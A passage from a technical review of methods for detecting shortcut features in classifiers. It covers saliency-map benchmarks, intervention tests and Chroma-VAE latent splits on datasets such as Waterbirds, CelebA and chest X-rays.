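- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with any piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for piecewise linear behaviour.

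Under these assumptions, any rule that decides between two behaviours from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a dependence when there is one, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports none. Each rate is for the network on which the rule does worst. A coin toss already reaches the upper limit on the two rates combined, so no rule can beat it.

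An example with one feature t, whose baseline is 0 and current value is 1, shows why. Completeness requires the attribution of t to be S(1) − S(0), regardless of the scores in between. For each of the three networks below, the score is linear between the listed points.

| Network | S(0) | S(0.8) | S(1) | S(1.2) | Attribution | Largest effect of moving t by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
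| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to small changes. A and C have different attributions, although neither responds to small changes. For more features, the proof adds up functions like these and uses linearity to handle one feature at a time.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce networks like B. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that even for the simple family S(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25–50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to identify which features the output was sensitive to. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Input gradients did better on some tabular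 data, but on images all the methods were close to chance. But the image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't show how well a map would detect a tag that covers hundreds of pixels.

The theorem also concerns small changes, but removing a tag can be a large change. If removal takes the feature to its baseline and the network adds up its features, integrated gradients gives the exact change in the output. For example, Network C would lose 1 point if t fell to 0, and t's attribution is 1. This no longer holds when features interact, as in the example with min(t, h).

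Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The input gradient isn't complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to determine perfectly whether changing a feature changes the output, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the network on many altered inputs. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the network's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. It takes this many runs because the search covers combinations of ten separate pixel values. Someone who already knows what the watermark looks like can add or remove it as a whole, which takes two runs per image.

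## Do saliency maps agree with interventions?

To test a saliency map, researchers must already know whether the network depends on a particular feature. Several groups have arranged this by planting a feature in the training data. In these tests, the maps often highlight a visible feature that the network uses, but they also tend to highlight features it ignores, and they do worse on features such as blur.

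### Tags, stripes and blur

In the 2022 study that planted "MGH" tags on hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used spurious scores to sort networks into those that relied on the tag, stripes or a blurred background and those that relied on none of them, then compared the two groups. The networks' tasks were estimating bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog. The study tested four kinds of saliency map: input gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image.

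They measured three things:

- Known features: how closely the map of a network that uses the tag, computed for a tagged image, resembles an ideal map in which only the tag is bright.
- Unknown features: how closely the maps of a faulty and a sound network resemble each other on untagged images. A high score is bad here, because nothing in the map would hint at the fault.
- False alarms: how closely the map of a network that ignores the tag, computed for a tagged image, resembles the ideal map for a network that uses it.

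They measured resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Each cell below lists the known-feature score first, then the false-alarm score.

| Map | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
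| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On bone age, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the network used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 when it didn't. The difference is in the right direction but small, and it almost disappears on dog breeds. For input gradients on dog breeds, it reverses. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores for both kinds of network, which fits its tendency to trace edges regardless of what the network has learned.

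Some of the false alarms may be partly correct, because a network could count as sound even if the tag shifted its scores.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that this problem is general and that saliency maps depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how useful it is for the task. It reconsiders a well-known case in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers then found that the watermark was specific to that class. People took the two observations together as proof that such maps reveal shortcuts. But a conspicuous watermark might also be bright on the map of a network that ignores it.

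The maps scored much lower for networks that relied on a blurred background, at 0.13 to 0.35 against the ideal map across the three tasks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects such a feature. However, their appendix lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the bone-age networks that relied on blur, under a label that the paper doesn't define. The equivalent list for the tag roughly matches the main results, so the two sets of blur scores are hard to reconcile.

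### What the similarity score rewards

SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x of the map and the same window y of the ideal map, the standard formula is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)),

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance and σ_xy the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

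If the tag fills 5% of the image, the ideal map is black in the other 95%. A completely black map doesn't show the tag, but its SSIM is about 0.95 because it matches the ideal map everywhere else. A map that shows the tag perfectly but has faint speckle elsewhere, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05 each, scores about 0.01 in the speckled windows and only 0.06 overall. SSIM may therefore depend more on how dark the rest of the map is than on whether the tag is bright.

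This also makes it hard to compare the tag with blur. The ideal map for a blurred background is bright over a large area, and a speckled map can't resemble it even if every speckle is in the background. So part of the drop in the scores may come from SSIM rather than from the maps.

Another weakness of the ideal map is that it assumes the network uses only the tag. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag usually changes the prediction, but the network may still use the bones. The tag appeared with only one of the five age classes, so the network needed the bones to tell the other four apart. A map that highlights both the tag and the bones could therefore be more accurate than the ideal one.

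For unknown features, three of the four maps had bone-age similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. This is weak similarity by the group's rule of thumb, so the maps of the faulty and sound networks looked quite different even on untagged images. That seems to conflict with the conclusion that the maps give no warning. It would have helped to report the similarity between two sound networks from different training runs, which might be just as low. The engineer in the group's example has only one network, so she has no sound network's map to compare with hers.

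### Forcing a network to use the feature

Zhou and colleagues found the same flaw in an earlier test, in which networks learned to tell dogs from birds in images where the background always matched the animal. A correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. But a network trained on these images was accurate when it saw the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so a map that highlighted the dog wasn't necessarily wrong.

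Their solution was to make the rest of the image useless:

1. Take photos of two bird species. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photo whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on test photos prepared in the same way.

A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). For r = 0.5, this limit is 50%, and such a network has about a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of classifying at least 95% of the 200 test photos correctly. For r = 0.9, the chance is 0.8%, so high accuracy is weaker evidence that the network uses the artefact when the original labels are mostly intact.

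The correct region also included every place where an artefact could have appeared, so a map didn't lose points for highlighting an empty corner when the network used the absence of a watermark.

The group trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur around the edges, a darker centre, a colour shift or random pixels. Of these networks, 70% were more than 95% accurate, so they had to be relying almost entirely on the artefact, and nearly all of the map's brightness should have been in the artefact's region. None of the five map methods consistently put it there. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its brightness in these regions, which covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40% there.

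Pixels inside the region were about 3.3 times as bright as those outside. Someone who knew where to look would probably notice the difference. But almost a third of the brightness was on parts of the photo that contained no information about the label.

SHAP did best with watermarks. Its share of brightness rose as the network became more accurate during training and was higher for larger watermarks. For most other combinations of map and artefact, the trends were weak or inconsistent, which matters because people need maps most for artefacts they can't easily see.

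Zhou and colleagues then varied r from 0.5 to 1 in another 120 networks, so that the birds themselves became more useful. They used Shapley values, which divide the network's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the photo. For a network with accuracy p, the artefact's share should be at least

(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1),

which for a perfect network falls from 100% at r = 0.5 to 50% at r = 1. SHAP followed this decline for watermarks. Input gradients did so only on photos that had the watermark, and there was no such trend for the other artefacts.

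These results are less damaging than the ones at r = 0.5, because the formula doesn't measure dependence on the watermark. At r = 1, a network could use only the bird, and the formula would still assign at least half of the credit to the watermark. Adding and removing the watermark would have given a better reference for these networks.

### Do networks with better maps generalise better?

Viviano and colleagues found that X-ray networks with better-placed saliency maps didn't reliably generalise better. For each training method, they measured generalisation by how well the network separated sick from healthy patients after the shortcut had reversed (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They measured map placement by comparing the map's brightest pixels with a region marked in advance as relevant, and dividing the area the two shared by their combined area.

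On the synthetic images of crosses, networks with better-placed maps did generalise better. The table shows the X-ray results for integrated gradients.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Surroundings scrambled in training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if scrambling changes the code | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
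| Penalty on gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, where the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the network with the best AUC had the worst overlap. The network with the gradient penalty had one of the two best overlaps but did no better than guessing.

This doesn't prove the maps were wrong about what each network used. A network can pick up the direction of the X-ray from inside the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut. An edit that changed only the direction would have measured each network's dependence on it, but the group had no such edit.

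One kind of map was made by intervention, by covering each cell of a 15 × 15 grid with zeros and recording how much the output changed. For pneumonia, these maps overlapped the marked region by 0.08 for the ordinary network and 0.04 for the one with the best AUC. So the mismatch isn't limited to gradient-based maps, although black squares are unlike the images the networks were trained on, and this could have caused some of the changes in output.

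The clearest conflict between a map and a network's behaviour comes from the synthetic images, where the network trained with scrambled surroundings generalised well even though its map still highlighted the misleading box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters trained on the relevant region also respond to similar shapes elsewhere, and a box has straight edges much like those of a cross. The box may still have shifted the network's score without changing its answer. Removing the box from the test images would have shown whether it did.

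### Can a map reveal a feature that isn't in the image?

Since a network can also use the absence of a tag, a map of an untagged image could in principle reveal the shortcut. Birchfield (2026) tested this in a small experiment with photos of cats and cars, reported in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes written mostly by an AI model. One network learned from ordinary photos, and another from photos in which every picture of a car had a white 5 × 5 square in its top left corner. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell inside that corner, which covers about 2% of the photo.

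| Network and test photos | Accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, with square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, with square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, without square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

When the square was present, both methods found it without false positives. When it was absent, Grad-CAM still peaked in the corner far more often than the input gradient did. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy than the input gradient when the shortcut isn't visible.

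That may be right, since the square was always in the same place and the network could learn to check there. But some of the 92% could be blank maps. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, which can leave the whole map at zero, and programs that look for the maximum of such a map usually return the first pixel, in the top left corner, where the square was. Moving the square to the bottom right and repeating the experiment would settle whether this happened.

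*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. A network had learned to recognise sheep by a patch in the training photos of sheep, and it mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes didn't reveal the patch. The paper describes this as expected and instead traces the prediction back to the training photos that influenced it, where maps clearly showed the patch.

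Zhou and colleagues also found that maps were often better at detecting when a watermark was present than when it was absent. So an unremarkable map for an untagged X-ray is poor evidence that the network ignores tags. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map for an image that has the suspected feature, and for the class associated with that feature in training.

Even then, saliency maps reveal the dependence more clearly on some images than on others. *ViG-Bias* (2024) examined a hair-colour classifier that relied on gender and found that Grad-CAM overlapped the face more on photos that went against the correlation between gender and hair colour. Such photos are scarce, and anyone who has enough of them can measure worst-group accuracy instead.

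### What people conclude from the maps

In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the participants were told about possible spurious features.

The faulty network's median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew what to look for. Sound networks with SmoothGrad maps were rated 4. So the maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty network.

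The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible features and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as "hospital tag". The user has to supply example images of the concept, so someone must already suspect that the classifier depends on it.

Poor saliency maps can also make people worse at predicting what a classifier will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with 1,150 participants that included a classifier trained on biased photos of huskies and wolves. Participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions, and those who had first studied uninformative explanations of its other decisions did worse than those who had seen no explanations.

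Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted words in film reviews as shortcuts and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students found 31.6% of the words using integrated gradients, 3.7% using the most influential training reviews, and 47.0% using a method that highlighted the important words within those reviews. Nine people are too few to rank the methods firmly.

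The students could also write their own inputs and see how the model responded. Those with integrated gradients did this about 22 times per task, so their results reflect both maps and interventions.

### Editing what the map highlights

A map can suggest which feature to edit, and the edit can then test whether the classifier depends on that feature. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with a classifier for offensive tweets. They collected the words that ranked highest across its mistakes, excluding known abusive terms, then hid each word in the tweets that contained it. The classifier depended on these words to very different degrees. Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6% and "trash" 5.0%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

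They also examined a sentiment classifier that used ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in 78% of the test reviews. Removing the rating changed only 9% of predictions, while inverting it (1 becomes 9, for example) changed 34%. Most of the highlighted ratings did not determine the prediction, and the map did not show which ones did.

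Some shortcuts aren't tied to particular words. For example, a model may predict that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. A perfect saliency map would then highlight nearly every word, and the reader would learn very little from it.

For images, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, built maps that are meant to separate the shortcut from the core feature. The method needs three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the spurious feature. It works like this:

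1. Make a saliency map from each network and rank the cells of a grid by brightness.
2. Use regression to remove whatever the balanced network's ranks can explain from the other two sets of ranks.
3. Standardise the remainders, and multiply them cell by cell. Positive products form the shortcut map.

Swapping the roles of the balanced network and the spurious-feature network produces a second map, for the core feature. An earlier paper on the method, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), combined the ranks over the whole dataset because most previous studies had examined maps one image at a time, without a statistical test. The newer version of the method also groups images with similar patterns.

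A cell can be bright on the shortcut map even when both networks rank it lower than expected, because the product of two negative remainders is positive. For example, remainders of −1.5 and −2 give a product of 3. Achara and colleagues warn against reading these maps as showing the true causes of a prediction.

To test the maps, they covered 12.5% of each image, choosing the cells that scored highest on the shortcut map, the cells that scored highest on the core map, or random cells. The table shows the results in percentage points for a vision transformer (ViT), with maps averaged over sets of similar images. The last column is the change in the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups.

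| Dataset and spurious feature | Accuracy, shortcut cells covered | Accuracy, core cells covered | Accuracy, random cells covered | Group gap, shortcut cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour; gender | −0.8 | −12.5 | −1.8 | +4.4 |
| Fluid around the lungs; sex | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 | −7.3 |
| Waterbirds; background | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital | −3.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +7.9 |
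| Skin cancer; image source | +0.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −3.7 |

The core maps clearly marked parts of the image that the network needed, but the evidence for the shortcut maps is much weaker. If those maps showed where the network detects the shortcut, covering the marked cells should have narrowed the gap between groups. Instead, the gap widened in seven of ten cases across the ViT and a ResNet. One reason may be that a background or tissue stain extends across the image, so the network can still detect it in the uncovered cells.

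The chest X-rays are the best case for the method. Its maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, which are plausible places to detect a patient's sex. In the ViT, covering these shortcut cells narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, while covering random cells widened it by 23.2. In the ResNet, covering shortcut cells narrowed the gap by 5.9 points and covering random cells narrowed it by 5.7, so the choice of cells made no clear difference.

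Covering part of an image can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the group also changed activations inside the network. They weakened activations where the shortcut map was bright and strengthened them where the core map was bright. This narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Randomly shuffled shortcut maps mostly left the gap unchanged or widened it.

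The shuffled control only weakened activations, though, so some of the benefit may come from boosting the core feature. That part of the benefit would be weak evidence that the shortcut map was right. For tumour tissue and skin cancer, weakening the shortcut regions without also boosting the core feature didn't reliably narrow the gap.

### When is a map worth having as well as an edit?

If the suspected feature is a tag that someone can add or remove cleanly, a saliency map adds almost nothing to the result of doing so. Suppose that, in trials on networks with known dependence, a map highlights the tag in 90% of networks that use it and 60% of those that don't. Someone who saw a 30% chance that a network used the tag should raise this to 39% if the map highlights it. Suppose also that adding the tag changes many predictions in 95% of networks that use it and 2% of those that don't. A positive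 result from that test alone raises the 30% to 95%. A map that highlights the tag would then raise it only to 97%, even if the two tests make independent errors.

(All these rates are invented, but the studies above suggest that false alarms from maps are common.)

If the map and a clean edit disagree, we should normally trust the edit. Zhou and colleagues mention one important exception in their criticism of tests that delete features one at a time. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two numbers, one for the tag and one for a shadow on the lung, and both are 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so each appears irrelevant. SHAP, with both features at 0 in the baseline, gives each half the credit. A bright tag on the map is then a good reason to repeat the edit on X-rays without a shadow, where the tag alone determines the score.

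Saliency maps are more useful when nobody knows what to edit, as with the word "white" in the tweets, or when the feature is hard to change. No one can cleanly change a patient's sex in an X-ray, but researchers can use a map to choose a region to cover or alter. Covering or altering it shows whether the network uses that region, though the region may contain more than the feature in question.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are certain to use a known feature before relying on a saliency map to check whether a classifier depends on a spurious one. It makes sense to include networks that are certain to ignore the known feature too, because otherwise a method that highlights every tag would get a perfect score.

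## What do the checks show when the spurious feature is only partly captured?

The blue patch is an unusually convenient spurious feature. One yes-or-no fact describes it completely, so z1 can hold nearly all of it and leave the face to z2. Other features don't divide so neatly, and the split can go wrong in several ways:

- z1 has too little room for the feature, and the rest of it ends up in z2.
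- z1 has more room than the feature needs and takes core features as well.
- z1 holds the feature, but z2 keeps a copy of it at a much smaller scale.
- The images contain several spurious features, and someone has tested only one of them.

### How much room z1 needs

Yang and colleagues varied the size of the code in their model of the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does. They tried codes of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and assigned a quarter, half or three-quarters of the dimensions to z1. The table lists how many dimensions each part had.

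| Size of the code | A quarter to z1 | Half to z1 | Three-quarters to z1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 in z1, 6 in z2 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| 16 | 4 in z1, 12 in z2 | 8 and 8 | 12 and 4 |
| 32 | 8 in z1, 24 in z2 | 16 and 16 | 24 and 8 |

Each model produced partial reconstructions of a green 6. With 8 latent dimensions, the samples were poor. The split worked best with 32 dimensions, a quarter of them in z1. In that model, samples that kept z1 preserved the colour but not the digit, while samples that kept z2 preserved the digit in either colour. As z1's share grew, samples that kept z1 looked more like the original 6, and samples that kept z2 looked less like it.

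This is probably because the decoder takes both z1 and z2 as input, so a spare dimension in either can store information about shape equally well. The label loss adds only a little more reason for z1 to contain shape information. Knowing the colour lowers this loss by about 0.37 per digit, and also knowing whether the digit is 5 or higher lowers it by only another 0.05.

Giving z1 more dimensions also leaves fewer for z2, which makes the pictures ambiguous. In the bottom right model, z2 has only eight dimensions. Its samples may lose the shape because z1 encodes it, or because eight dimensions are too few to describe it. A model with 24 dimensions in each part would help distinguish these explanations.

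Yang and colleagues recommend first choosing a total size that gives good complete reconstructions, then adjusting z1's share until z1 holds the shortcut but not the core feature. When the shortcut is already known, they suggest judging this by eye from partial reconstructions, which requires no group labels. This should reveal whether z1 has captured the shape of the digits.

A background is harder to fit into z1 than the blue patch, which is fully described by whether it is present. The head needs only one number, indicating land or water, to predict the label. But the decoder also has to reconstruct the waves, the trees and the horizon, and whatever doesn't fit in z1 goes into z2. Those details also reveal whether the scene is land or water, so storing that information in z1 doesn't keep it out of z2.

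Suppose ten independent numbers describe the background, and each differs between land and water by one standard deviation. If z1 holds four of them and z2 holds the other six, we can tell land from water 84% of the time using z1 alone and 89% of the time using z2 alone. Replacing z1 with noise would therefore leave the water in many of the decoded pictures, and someone could wrongly conclude that z1 holds no information about the background.

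Latent resampling has a similar problem when the classifier's head reads the whole code. If the head gives all ten numbers equal weight, replacing the four in z1 with values from the other type of background produces only 40% of the change in score that a full background swap would.

### A small copy in z2

On the coloured digits, Chroma-VAE's z2 classifier scored 72.5% on the ordinary test and 72.4% on the shifted one, close to the 75% limit for shape alone. The z1 head scored 89.0% and 14.5% on the same tests. These results suggest that z1 encodes colour and z2 encodes shape.

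However, the z2 classifier was a *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier, which labels a digit by a majority vote among the k training digits with the most similar codes. Yang and colleagues set k to the square root of the number of training images, or about 245 for the 60,000 digits in MNIST. *Shortcut Invariance* reports that the robustness "largely disappears" when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The paper attributes this to z2 still containing the colour at a smaller scale, because other classifiers can undo the scaling.

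Suppose, for example, that z2 has 24 coordinates. One is +0.1 for red digits and −0.1 for green ones, and the other 23 describe the shape, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance between two random digits is 46 in the shape coordinates alone, and a difference in colour adds 0.2² = 0.04. Even among a digit's 245 nearest neighbours, the farthest is at a squared distance of about 20, so colour would have almost no effect on which digits are neighbours.

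Logistic regression can give each coordinate its own weight. If the colour coordinate were ±1, the best weight for it would be ln 9, or about 2.2, because colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. At ±0.1, a weight of 22 gives exactly the same contribution to the score:

22 × 0.1 = 2.2 × 1.

The shape class agrees with the label 75% of the time, so it contributes only ln 3, or about 1.1. Whenever the two disagree, colour wins. The classifier is then right 90% of the time on the ordinary test and 10% of the time on the shifted one, as if nothing had shrunk the colour at all. (A strong penalty on large weights would discourage the weight of 22 and make logistic regression somewhat more robust.)

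Colour can also affect the nearest-neighbour classifier, because programmers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring distances. That would turn ±0.1 back into ±1, so a difference in colour would add 4 to the squared distance instead of 0.04.

### Why the decoder can miss it

The VAE's loss may explain such a copy. A latent dimension with a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 adds only 0.005 to the divergence term, compared with about 1.6 for the clearly separated values calculated earlier. The encoder has to compute the colour for z1 anyway, and z1 and z2 share its earlier layers, so a trace of colour could reach z2 with almost no increase in the loss.

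The decoder would learn to ignore this trace because, during training, it receives a random draw around the mean. When the draw comes from a normal distribution with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 1, its sign matches the colour only 54% of the time. The classifier receives the mean, whose sign always matches the colour, so it can predict the label perfectly from a copy that is nearly useless for drawing the digit.

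*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) calls a dimension *passive* if its mean stays near 0, its variance stays near 1 and the decoder does not use it. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that passive dimensions can correlate with other dimensions and so may still carry some information.

Latent resampling can instead overstate the effect of colour. Replacing the colour coordinate with standard normal noise typically moves the logistic regression's score by about 22, whereas changing the colour itself moves it by 4.4. Replacement values taken from other images would avoid this.

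### How strong is the objection?

*Shortcut Invariance* gives no accuracies for the other classifiers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The smaller shifts that Yang and colleagues measured in z2 when they flipped the colours are consistent with a scaled-down copy. The drop in the z2 classifier's accuracy when the blue patch moved to the other class is also consistent with one.

But part of the nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage may have nothing to do with colour. A quarter of the labels, chosen at random, disagree with the shape class. A neural network can memorise these exceptions, which lowers its accuracy on new digits, whereas a vote among 245 neighbours reduces their effect. Yang and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white digits, and it scored 60.8% on the ordinary test and 65.6% on the shifted one, well below the nearest-neighbour classifier.

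A small network trained on z2 could therefore do worse than nearest neighbours because it memorised labels, even if z2 contained no colour. Comparing its scores on the ordinary and shifted test sets would show whether it had memorised labels or used colour. Memorising labels lowers both scores, while using colour raises the ordinary score and lowers the shifted one. Logistic regression with 24 weights can't memorise thousands of exceptions, so a large gap between its two scores would be good evidence that z2 contains colour.

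Another test uses a variant described by Yang and colleagues, in which the final classifier is trained on partial reconstructions that keep z2, rather than on z2 itself. If the decoder ignores the small copy of colour in z2, the reconstructions don't contain it, and no classifier trained on them can amplify it. If the classifier trained on z2 depends on colour but the one trained on the reconstructions doesn't, the first must be using something that the decoder leaves out.

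Adding a penalty on dependence between z1 and z2 might not remove the copy. Distance correlation, a common choice, is computed from Euclidean distances between codes, which a coordinate of ±0.1 barely changes. Another method estimates the mutual information between z1 and z2 with a neural network, which can learn to amplify a small coordinate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares both kinds of penalty and finds differences between methods in the latent codes that don't appear in classification scores. Probing z2 is therefore still necessary when a classifier scores well on a shifted test.

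### Backgrounds, tissue slides and X-rays

Yang and colleagues expected Chroma-VAE to have trouble with backgrounds like those in Waterbirds, which contain much more information than a coloured patch. *Shortcut Invariance* tested it on that dataset and on microscope slides of tissue, where the task is to recognise tumours and the spurious feature is how the hospital stained and scanned the slide. The last two rows of the table show Yang and colleagues' own results for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

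| Test | Ordinary network | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 56.81% | 70.46% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 23.85% | 11.21% |
| Tissue slides, same hospitals as in training | 95.59% | 82.64% |
| Tissue slides, unseen hospitals | 81.63% | 74.45% |
| Chest X-rays, average | 85.0% | 59.9% |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 10.3% | 57.8% |

On Waterbirds, Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was less than half that of an ordinary network, even though the training set should have suited the method in one respect. It contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background always matched the label. Yang and colleagues argue that Chroma-VAE works better in this case because the shortcut is more likely to be the shortest description that predicts the label.

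*Shortcut Invariance* concludes that dividing the code fails when the spurious feature is as complex as a background. This is plausible, especially because using nearest neighbours does not prevent the failure here. A background fills most of the picture, so it probably accounts for most of the coordinates in z2 and most of the distance between two codes.

However, the average accuracy doesn't quite fit this explanation. The test set contains every bird type equally often on land and on water, so a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on average. The ordinary network scores close to that, but Chroma-VAE scores 70%.

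A classifier that labelled 12% of the images "waterbird" at random, without using either the bird or the background, would have an average accuracy of about 71%, because landbirds make up 78% of the test images. Its worst-group accuracy would be 12%. Chroma-VAE's figures are almost the same, so its z2 may contain too little usable information about the birds, and the classifier may mostly be predicting the more common label. The accuracy for each of the four groups, or the share of predictions that change after a background swap, would show how much of the failure comes from the background.

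The tissue slides are ambiguous in a similar way. Chroma-VAE was 7 points less accurate than the ordinary network on slides from unseen hospitals, but 13 points less accurate on slides from familiar ones. Its accuracy fell by 8.2 points from familiar to unseen hospitals, while the ordinary network's fell by 14.0. So the low score on unseen hospitals is not good evidence that z2 kept the hospital's staining. More likely, the code lost much of the detail that distinguishes tumours from healthy tissue.

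### A robust classifier that knows very little

The chest X-rays came from two collections, and each collection's machines left recognisable traces in the background. In training, 90% of the images from one collection were negative for pneumonia and 90% of those from the other were positive. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, the best result among the methods Yang and colleagues compared.

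But random guessing would score 50% in every group, which is enough for 39.7 of the 47.5 points of improvement. The average accuracy of 59.9% confirms that the z2 classifier had little useful information. Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first one got wrong, reached 64.2% on average and 52.3% in the worst group.

The partial reconstructions looked more encouraging than these scores. Samples that kept z2 resembled the original X-ray, especially near the centre, where the signs of pneumonia are. But a reconstruction can resemble the original overall and still lack the faint shadows that matter for the diagnosis.

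Yang and colleagues suggest that the VAE modelled the X-rays too poorly to capture all the useful features. Alternatively, z1 may have encoded those features along with the background. Training one classifier on z1 and another on z2 would help to distinguish these explanations. Using images from a single collection would prevent either classifier from relying on the difference between collections. If the classifier on z1 did well, z1 contains signs of pneumonia that the classifier on z2 needed. If both did badly, the VAE probably never encoded those signs in a usable form.

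Chroma-VAE did much better on pictures of digits and garments like those described earlier, with the digit as the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 0.61% for an ordinary network. The whole code had only eight dimensions, four of them in z2, so z2 perhaps had little room for details of the digit.

*Shortcut Invariance* also lists Chroma-VAE's results on two CelebA tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 54.40% for hair colour and 53.10% for attractiveness. These and the average accuracies are identical to those in the original paper, and the reported spread over training runs is 0.00, so they appear to be copied rather than independently replicated. The Waterbirds and tissue-slide results add new evidence.

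### Several spurious features at once

Even a perfect split deals only with the spurious features that end up in z1. In the blue-patch photos, gender also predicted hair colour, since blond men are rare in CelebA. Once z1 holds the patch, gender adds little to the head's predictions, but the decoder still needs it to draw the face, so gender probably ends up in z2. Moving the patch to the other class leaves the link between gender and hair colour intact, so the z2 classifier could still depend on gender despite its good result on that test.

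Alavi analyses a simplified linear model with one core feature and several spurious ones, which are independent of one another among images with the same label. Each feature has a strength s. For a logistic regression with unlimited data, a feature that agrees with the label at a rate ρ has the strength

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

If the core feature is intact, the classifier's margin on an image is

M = s_core + (sum of s over spurious features that agree with the label) − (sum of s over those that disagree).

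The prediction is correct exactly when M is positive.

In a related model, every feature always agrees with the label in training. Suppose the core feature in this model has strength 1 and two spurious features have strength 0.8 each.

| Spurious features that disagree with the label | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | correct |
| One | 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | correct |
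| Both | 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 | wrong |

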